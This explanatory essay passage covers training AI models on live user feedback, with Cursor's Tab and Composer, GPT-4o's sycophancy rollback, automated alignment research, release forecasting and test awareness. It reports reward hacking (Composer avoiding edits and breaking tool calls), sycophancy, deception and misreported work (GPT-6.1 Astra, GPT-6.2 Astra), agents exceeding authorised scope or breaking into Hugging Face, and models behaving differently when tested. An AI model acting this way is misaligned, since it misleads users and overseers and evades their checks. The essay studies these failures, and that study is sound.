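The experiments also train each model only once, on a fixed set of past conversations. Jin and colleagues expect a model that keeps updating from its own users to gain much more, partly because people may give more feedback when they know the model will learn from it. But repeated updates can harm a model. Some of Kongsilp's models collapsed after training on their own failed attempts, which had been mistaken for successes.

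The studies mostly compare training on users' reactions with training on no reactions. To find out whether feedback from real users is necessary, a researcher would need to have paid testers and ordinary users react to the same answers, train a model on each set of reactions, and compare the models on new questions. The public logs contain only ordinary users' reactions.

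## Products trained on live user signals

A company with a popular product can train on reactions to the model it is serving today instead of relying on old public logs. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with two models and has published unusually detailed accounts of both. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit as they type. Its Composer model is an agent that takes a request, searches the project, edits files and runs commands.

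### Tab: fewer suggestions, more of them accepted

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, its suggestion appears in the editor. The programmer either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing, so Cursor gets a judgment on the suggestion almost at once.

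Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and a programmer's next step can't always be predicted, so a good model should sometimes suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used a filter for this. In 2022 a programmer named Parth Thakkar found that Copilot scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead chose to train the suggestion model to make fewer unwanted suggestions.

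Jain gives a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance that the user accepts it is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of +0.15. At a 10% chance, the expected reward is −0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

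The training algorithm estimates how to change the model's parameters $\theta$ from

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s,\theta)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

where $s$ is the state of the user's code, $a$ is the suggestion, $\pi$ is the probability the model gave it, and $R$ is the reward. Accepted suggestions become more probable and rejected ones less probable. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model that is being updated. Researchers call such data *on-policy*. After each update Cursor needs new reactions to the new version, and to get them it has to put that version in front of users.

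One round of deploying a version and collecting users' reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per round, though many of them would have led to no suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of every 79, and unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. That improves the product, but it doesn't show that the model got better at writing code.

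A developer without users could partly replace user feedback by recording paid programmers at work and checking whether the model's guess matched what they typed next. But people also accept good suggestions that they wouldn't have typed themselves, and a recording can't show how often that happens.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), describe a similar loop for Composer:

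1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, to people using the product.
2. The editor records what they do with its work, such as keeping an edit or sending a complaint.
3. Cursor's systems turn billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals.
4. The training program adjusts all of the model's weights.
5. Cursor runs the new version on its fixed tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
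6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new version and starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

Jackson and colleagues train on real users because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor can copy a software project for the model to practise on, but a simulated programmer imitates a real one imperfectly, as the studies found with simulated customers. Training on real users removes that error.

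Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 with an A/B test among people using Auto, a setting in which Cursor picks the model for them.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three improvements are small, but they come from people doing their own work. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the margins of error, the starting rates or the number of training rounds. The largest change is in waiting time, which can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. The increase in the share of edits that survive is ambiguous, because a model could also achieve it by avoiding difficult edits.

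### Two rewards that backfired

Composer at one point learned to avoid difficult edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so training favoured asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some clarifying questions are useful, but the reward never discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

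The other reward hack involved *tool calls*, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so training rewarded Composer for breaking its own tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. With made-up rewards of +1 for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for a discarded example, a real attempt at a task the model completes 30% of the time earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a broken tool call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

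Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training because the model can exploit every step between the user and the reward. They also argue that it is harder to get away with, since real users who are trying to get something done will object to cheating that would only earn a higher score in a simulation. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

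The two cases only partly support this claim. In both, the rules that Cursor's engineers had written for turning behaviour into a reward either left out users' unhappiness or gave it too little weight. Cursor says its own monitoring caught the fall in edits, and doesn't mention complaints. The condition that the reward "truly captures what users want" is also hard to meet, as OpenAI found when it added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training.

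### How much simulation achieved

Cursor gets most of Composer's ability from training without live users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of this training. The company started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and continued its pretraining on a large amount of data, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions, where the model attempted each task several times and was rewarded for correct, concise and well-written code.

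The table shows the results on CursorBench and two public benchmarks, all measured with Cursor's own software around the model.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (starting point for Composer 2) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 2 scored 25 points higher on CursorBench than the model it was built from and 17 points higher than Composer 1.5. These gains can't be compared directly with the 2 or 3% gains in how users react, because a 17-point improvement on a benchmark might change users' behaviour a lot or a little. Cursor could measure the effect with an A/B test of Composer 1.5 and Composer 2 that tracks how many edits users keep and how often they send dissatisfied follow-ups, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

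The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual may also be smaller than it looks. Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on that test, almost the same as Composer 2's 73.7, so much of the 8.6-point difference in the table could come from how well each model fits Cursor's software.

Cursor has also trained some aspects of product quality without live reactions. It gives extra rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. To make the model quick on easy requests, it subtracts a penalty that depends on the effort $x$, a weighted count of things like tokens and tool calls:

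$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for example, the penalty is 2 for 3 units of effort and 18 for 99 units. The average penalty per unit is higher in the short session (0.67) than in the long one (0.18) because users notice a delay more when the task is simple. A formula can therefore include a programmer's impatience in the reward, although somebody has to decide how steep to make the penalty.

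Real use still shaped the simulation, because Cursor chose training tasks to match the most common ways people use its product. It took the tasks in CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents. These tasks require larger code changes than those in the public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison, and have shorter descriptions. The median CursorBench task requires changing 181 lines of code and has a 390-character description, while those benchmarks have medians of 7 to 10 lines and 1,185 to 3,055 characters. Cursor learned from its staff as well as its customers, which fits the idea that a company's own employees can be its first users.

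### Why Cursor doesn't train only on users

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains why the company uses simulation when it has so much user data. He says live training is still quite inefficient, because each update has to be very large and expensive chips stand idle while the company waits for reactions to the latest version. He also says live training can't create a model from scratch. The model "has to be good already," because people won't use a bad one and so won't give feedback on it.

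Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied computing infrastructure for the training, gives two more reasons in the same interview, where he calls live training the "cherry on top." In a simulation, the developer can have the model try a task 16 or even 128 times and reinforce the best attempts. A user makes a request once and sees one answer. If they complain, the developer has no other attempts to show whether the answer was poor or the request was very hard, which is also why live training needs so much data. His other reason is that a failed attempt gives a customer a bad experience, whereas in a simulation it only wastes some computing time.

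Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment and then uses tricks that raise its reward there, a problem that real users' projects don't have.

Together with the benchmark results, this suggests that, at least at Cursor, simulated tasks teach the model to reason, use tools and write correct code. Feedback from live users then seems to adjust a model that can already do the work. Cassano hopes that live feedback will play a much bigger part one day, so this division may be temporary.

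### What sets the delay

Composer's five-hour update cycle includes the time a user takes to react to a suggested edit, which Jackson and colleagues say is within an hour. Enough users have to react for the signal to stand out from the noise, and then the company has to train, test and deploy. More computing power can shorten the training and testing, and more users can shorten the collection, but neither can make a person react sooner.

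How many reactions are enough depends on the size of the change. For an A/B test on something that a user either does or doesn't do, a common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the usual rate and $\delta$ is the change in that rate that the developer wants to detect. The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no change.

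Cursor hasn't said how often its users send dissatisfied follow-ups. If 10% of requests draw one and the reported 3.13% fall is relative, the rate drops from 10% to 9.687%. That makes $\delta$ 0.00313, so each group needs 16 × 0.09 / 0.00313², or about 147,000 users. If dissatisfied follow-ups are rarer, the test needs more users.

| Requests that draw a dissatisfied follow-up | Users needed per group |
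|---|---|
| 5% | 310,000 |
| 10% | 147,000 |
| 20% | 65,000 |

These figures count one request per user. More requests from the same person also help, but less than a request from someone new, because people who complain once tend to complain again.

A product with 100 million daily users could show the new version to 1% of them and compare that group with another 1%. Each group would gain about a million people a day and reach the 147,000 people it needs in three and a half hours. Cursor had more than one million paying users around the time of its sale, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *SpaceX Acquires Cursor for $60 Billion*, so the two groups would need a little under a third of them. A start-up with 10,000 daily users would need at least 29 days to fill both groups, and might never fill them if the same people came back every day.

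Smaller improvements are much harder to detect, because the number of users needed grows with the square of the precision. If the 3.13% improvement had built up evenly over ten rounds of training, each round would have contributed about 0.3%, and confirming one round's gain would take about 15 million users per group. Cursor can't run a test that large in every five-hour training round. Its fixed tests can catch a version that is clearly worse, but it takes many rounds to tell whether users prefer the newer versions.

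Some outcomes take a fixed time to measure, however many users a product has. To learn whether people still use a product 28 days after trying a new version, a company has to wait 28 days. In the meantime, it can keep releasing new versions and look for an early signal that predicts who will stay, but it needs some 28-day tests to check whether that signal is accurate.

Longer tasks will probably lengthen the wait as well. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, since the user judges a finished piece of work instead of one edit. Cassano agrees that Cursor, which has worked to shorten its cycle, will have to lengthen it again.

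As a rough calculation of how the two effects might combine, suppose that a programmer who now reacts to 20 edits a day will react to 4 finished tasks a day. Collecting the same number of reactions would take five times as long. If people complain about 20% of finished tasks instead of 10% of edits, the company needs only 65,000 reactions per group instead of 147,000, but collecting them still takes more than twice as long as before. These numbers are guesses, and clearer feedback might help training more than it helps an A/B test. But the feedback would have to be much better to make up for the smaller amount.

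### SpaceX buys the company

In April 2026 Cursor began training models with SpaceXAI, the AI business that Elon Musk had merged into SpaceX. SpaceX then bought Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor (2026) announced the completion of the sale on 14 August and said it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world."

Cursor's data went into SpaceXAI's Grok models even before the sale was complete. Cursor reports that the training data for Grok 4.5, released in July, included trillions of tokens recording how developers and agents worked with code and software tools. SpaceXAI then trained Grok 4.6 further on anonymised records of work in Cursor. Unlike the five-hour loop, this approach uses a store of past interactions, as researchers do with WildChat, but the store is far larger, more recent and full of professional work.

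The price of Cursor covered its business as well as its data. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), an analysts' note from before the sale, puts the price at 30 times Cursor's annual revenue at the time. PitchBook expected SpaceX to use Cursor's product records, coding data and engineers to strengthen Grok, which it called lagging. It also listed the customers and the new sales channel among the benefits. Nobody has published a separate price for the data, and there may not be one, since buyers of a popular product's records usually want the product too.

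The models' results don't isolate the value of Cursor's data either, because none of the releases came with a version trained in the same way without it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported SpaceXAI's claim that Grok 4.5 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, though not the largest and latest models from SpaceXAI's competitors. Grok 4.6 had a longer run of supplementary training than Grok 4.5, which Cursor says included curated data generated by models. For Grok 4.7, Cursor describes a larger base model and a longer reinforcement learning run, weighted towards problems that take many hours.

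### What companies may train on

A company's terms of use may prevent it from training on much of its users' data. Cursor's terms have offered customers a "privacy mode" with a promise that neither Cursor nor anyone else will train on their code. If half of all usage is under such terms, every estimate of collection time above doubles. Large companies working on confidential code have the most reason to opt out of training, and their projects probably differ most from the public code that every AI developer can already train on. Knowledge Hub Media reports that 64% of the Fortune 500 use Cursor, but many of those companies may contribute nothing to training.

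The sale made these promises more sensitive, because the data could now be useful to a much larger AI developer. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that Cursor engineers discovered a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal AI agent that Cursor was helping to build. The investigation doesn't establish that confidential data reached SpaceX, but it shows that a developer relying on user data has to keep track of who agreed to what. This is much less of a problem with paid experts, because they produce their work for training.

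SpaceXAI's summary of its models' training content lists public posts from the social network X, data from users and contractors, third-party content and material the company generated itself. It doesn't break down the total by source, so outsiders can't tell how much came from people using a product.

People in the industry disagree about how useful this data is. Cassano thinks any company with a lot of usage and a product to optimise should train its own models, and Dzhulgakov calls usage data one of the most powerful things an application company has. Both have something to gain from this view, since Cursor trains such models and Fireworks sells the means to train them. Some other practitioners say user data has always fallen short of expectations, and that companies have hurt their models with it about as often as they have improved them. The evidence for both views is mostly anecdotal.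 Cursor's own published gains, 2 or 3% for Composer and rather more for Tab, fall somewhere between the two.

### Do companies with more users have stronger models?

If user feedback were essential to capability, the companies with the most users should have the strongest models, but the user numbers that companies announce are a poor way to test this. Some count weekly users, others count monthly users or paying customers, and some include anyone who meets an assistant inside another app. A company may also be unable to train on many of the conversations, and requests for recipes are not much help in training a coding agent.

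A large audience is not enough to give an AI company a wide and lasting lead in capability. OpenAI's ChatGPT has far more users than Anthropic's Claude, and Google and Meta can put an assistant in front of billions of people through products they already own, but none of the three companies has such a lead over Anthropic.

Coding allows a closer comparison. The table gives scores that Cursor published with Grok 4.7, each at a high or maximum effort setting. CursorBench 4.0 is a later, harder version of the benchmark described above.

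| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (software engineering) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long terminal tasks) | 37.6% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work) | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
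| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Claude leads on CursorBench, a test Cursor designed around its own product, although SpaceXAI had trillions of tokens of Cursor's data and Anthropic presumably did not. Grok's largest lead is in legal work, where records of people writing software should help least. So Cursor's user data doesn't seem to have determined which model is best at those users' tasks. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The company that published the comparison also owns one of the competing models, though that makes Claude's lead more believable.

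However, Anthropic has many programmers to learn from. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as having captured the market for software engineering models with their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. For coding, the number of working programmers who use a company's agent would matter more than its total number of users, and Anthropic might rank near the top on that measure. The result therefore counts more against the value of Cursor's particular data than against the value of user data in general.

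Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5, trailed American models by more on short, vague requests from working programmers than on the well-specified problems of a public test, as one would expect if they had learned less from professional users. On CursorBench, which uses such requests, the Composer 2 report gives Kimi K2.5 a score of 36.0 and GLM-5 42.7, against 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 58.2 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Multilingual, the developers' own figures were much closer, at 73.0 for Kimi K2.5, 73.3 for GLM-5 and 77.8 for Opus 4.6. But Cursor points out that public benchmarks leak into training data, which inflates scores on them, and a model that has never worked inside Cursor's software may do badly on CursorBench for that reason alone.

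Four other differences between companies make the overall comparison hard to read:

- Computing power varies enormously. Cassano says that Cursor had tens of thousands of chips for its own training, compared with millions at the largest laboratories.
- Skilled researchers move between companies, and an acquisition brings them along with the data. PitchBook listed Cursor's engineers among the things that SpaceX would use.
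- Companies learn from each other's models. A developer that trains on a rival's answers, on purpose or because the answers are all over the web, gets some of the benefit of the rival's users without having any.
- Good models attract users. A company could have both the best model and the most users because the model came first.

With fewer than ten leading companies, no statistical method could separate the effect of users from all four of these.

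The last of them may also work in both directions. People with the hardest problems have the most reason to use the strongest model available, so a company that leads for any reason may receive the most instructive requests. Its rivals would still have users, but not the ones they most need to learn from. This matters less if a model can produce hard problems for itself. Models increasingly can in programming and mathematics when a program can check the answers, as *Absolute Zero* showed on a small scale. But a user's half-finished project is often at a more useful level of difficulty than an unsolved conjecture, which is too hard to learn from if every attempt fails. The user can also usually tell whether the agent has finished the project.

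## Assistant behaviour and alignment: which faults only users reveal

People can usually tell whether a coding agent has finished a job, but they are worse at noticing when a chatbot agrees with them too readily. Developers also worry about assistants that deceive people, invent facts or do things nobody authorised. They can test for many of these faults before release, but some may appear only once the public uses the model. The best-documented fault that tests missed was in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI explained in two published accounts.

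### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a person, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

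OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding *sycophancy* in check. Sycophancy is a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and users' ratings sometimes favour it. OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its signals, but a made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the candid answer gets the higher reward when

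$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w > 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

The candid answer scores higher only if $w$, the weight given to clicks, is below one third. If one change raises the weight from 0 to 0.2, the candid answer still leads by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change of the same size raises it to 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which people give before they know whether the advice was good.

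The update then passed most of its checks. Its results on the fixed test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. But the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also just added to training. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model that flatters more will score better in both training and the A/B test.

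Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process didn't test for it. It had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' unease, and it released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everybody on Friday. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

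OpenAI found that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

### Did finding it take millions of users?

Users' ratings helped cause this fault, and wide use exposed it within two days. A developer could therefore use people's reactions to look for faults without training on those reactions. OpenAI has kept ratings as a training signal because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but it said it would put much more weight on long-term satisfaction.

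OpenAI discovered the sycophancy problem through the release, but it probably could have found it another way. Researchers had published work on measuring sycophancy in 2023, and after the rollback OpenAI promised to add such tests to its release process. If it had run one in early April, it might have caught the problem without involving the public.

Wide use taught OpenAI that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before. A sycophancy test would have missed this change. A tester may shrug off an assistant that is a little too enthusiastic about a business plan, but the same enthusiasm is more dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication.

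### Ten faults that already had tests

Once researchers have described a fault and built tests for it, AI systems can do much of the work of reducing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, hallucination and privacy violations. Each fault had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on and another that they never saw.

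Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. It then posted the score for the other agents to see and build on. A separate AI monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.

The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

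$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents maximised the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, which is zero if any one score fails to improve, so they couldn't do well by improving one score and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general ability.

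According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The leading method for each fault also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced the faults in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, all with published work on one of the faults, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

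The researchers got one attempt and no chance to see their results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They take it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine the results. Cost also favours this division, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and they paid the human researchers $150.

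In a second experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten faults, so the model trained on its data and the released one may differ more in other ways.

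Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these became a reported result, but the team warns that a researcher more determined to cheat could manipulate the tests themselves.

None of this depended on feedback from users, but the agents didn't discover the ten faults either. Chen and colleagues chose them because they were already widely studied. An earlier version of the paper had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chatbot users had little to do with identifying some of the faults. The paper's references include a 2004 field experiment on whether employers treat applicants called Emily and Greg better than those called Lakisha and Jamal, and researchers worried about power-seeking machines long before there were any to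 test. The public probably did more to reveal jailbreaks, since many people enjoyed tricking early chatbots.

The agents need a benchmark for a fault before they can reduce it. Chen and colleagues expect benchmarks to be missing for faults that are new, rare, or too minor in weaker models for anyone to have measured them. They suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a full test. A single complaint from a user or report from a staff member could then be enough to start the process.

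Other methods search for faults as well as fixing them. Abstractive red-teaming, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, looks for categories of request that reliably make a model act out of character. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, jailbreaks and political bias with little human help. The ten-fault study didn't measure political bias.

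### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it had found in its own tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* also reports improvements, including better writing, more independent work on complex jobs and less "model laziness".

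OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra went the opposite way from its decision on GPT-4o, where good results had outweighed the testers' doubts. This time the evidence was easier to act on. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which doesn't name the evaluations. A developer can also check an agent's account of its work against a log of the commands it ran, but no log records whether an answer was too flattering.

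An unreleased model can still cause harm. During a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face wasn't using the agents. Faults like this can come to light without any users, but the people who discover them may be the victims.

Finding a fault before release also doesn't guarantee a fix. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI knew about this fault without learning it from the public, but judged the model fit for release and released it.

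### Replaying old conversations

Developers can also test a new model on what people have already asked an older one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes information that could identify the user, and cuts each one off after one of the user's messages. The candidate model then writes the next reply. If someone asked GPT-5.2 for help with a lease, GPT-5.4 receives the same request and earlier messages. AI graders count how often misbehaviour occurs in the new replies to forecast how often it will occur after release.

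In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

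The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. OpenAI's usual safety tests use difficult prompts chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

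The assumption that rates would stay the same was harder to beat. Replay was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no better overall. It did better where the rate had changed a lot, and was more accurate in 8 of those 11 cases. Developers most need to know about these cases, although they can't tell in advance which they will be.

The largest forecasting error involved *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product, including how tools behaved. They estimate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect set-up, so changes in what people asked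 mattered less.

Replay's main success also involves calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared with GPT-5.1. An automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. But this was a retrospective check on a single, fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence that replay can find new faults in general.

Rare faults are harder. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure anything that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. The chance of seeing a fault with rate $q$ at least once in $n$ replies is

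$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

In a million replies, a fault that occurs once in 200,000 has an over 99% chance of appearing at least once, but one that occurs once in ten million has a less than 10% chance. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each received just one reply a week, the rarer fault would occur about 50 times a week, and somebody might report it.

Replay needs past users, but they don't have to be the developer's own. Williams and colleagues also tried it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent traffic. They were right about which of two models was better about 64% of the time, against 50% by chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes public chats as a way for outsiders to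 evaluate models without access to private traffic.

### When a model recognises a test

Real conversations are especially valuable if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behaviour tests. An assistant that stays within its authorised scope only when it detects an evaluation would pass the test and then misbehave in use.

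Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests, often from clues such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. Replay therefore seems to keep the model from recognising a test for now, at least in ordinary chat, because a real person wrote what it is reading.

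Agents are harder to test this way because they run commands and read files that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with coding agents. At first, an AI judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original record, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, which means the judge did about as well as if it had guessed. OpenAI later ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra.

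OpenAI can learn a great deal from its employees' records about how agents behave on software projects, but less about what a lonely teenager asks at night or how someone with no technical background reacts when an agent deletes a file.

### Faults that show in people's reactions

Past requests can't show how people respond to a new model's answers. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used people's responses to look for faults. AI judges searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then tried to work out whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec.

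One user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The assistant did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup, and it wrote code that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained that all their data was gone. To find this fault, a tester would have had to invent a similarly ambiguous request. In another conversation, the assistant ended almost every message with the same offer of further help, eight times in a row. Each message looked fine on its own, so a test that scores one reply at a time would miss the fault.

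Sheahan stresses that the method doesn't use people's mood as a training target. Training an assistant to keep people cheerful would risk repeating the GPT-4o mistake, since an assistant can avoid upsetting people by agreeing with them. Searching for unhappy conversations is less risky because the judge still has to identify what the assistant did wrong.

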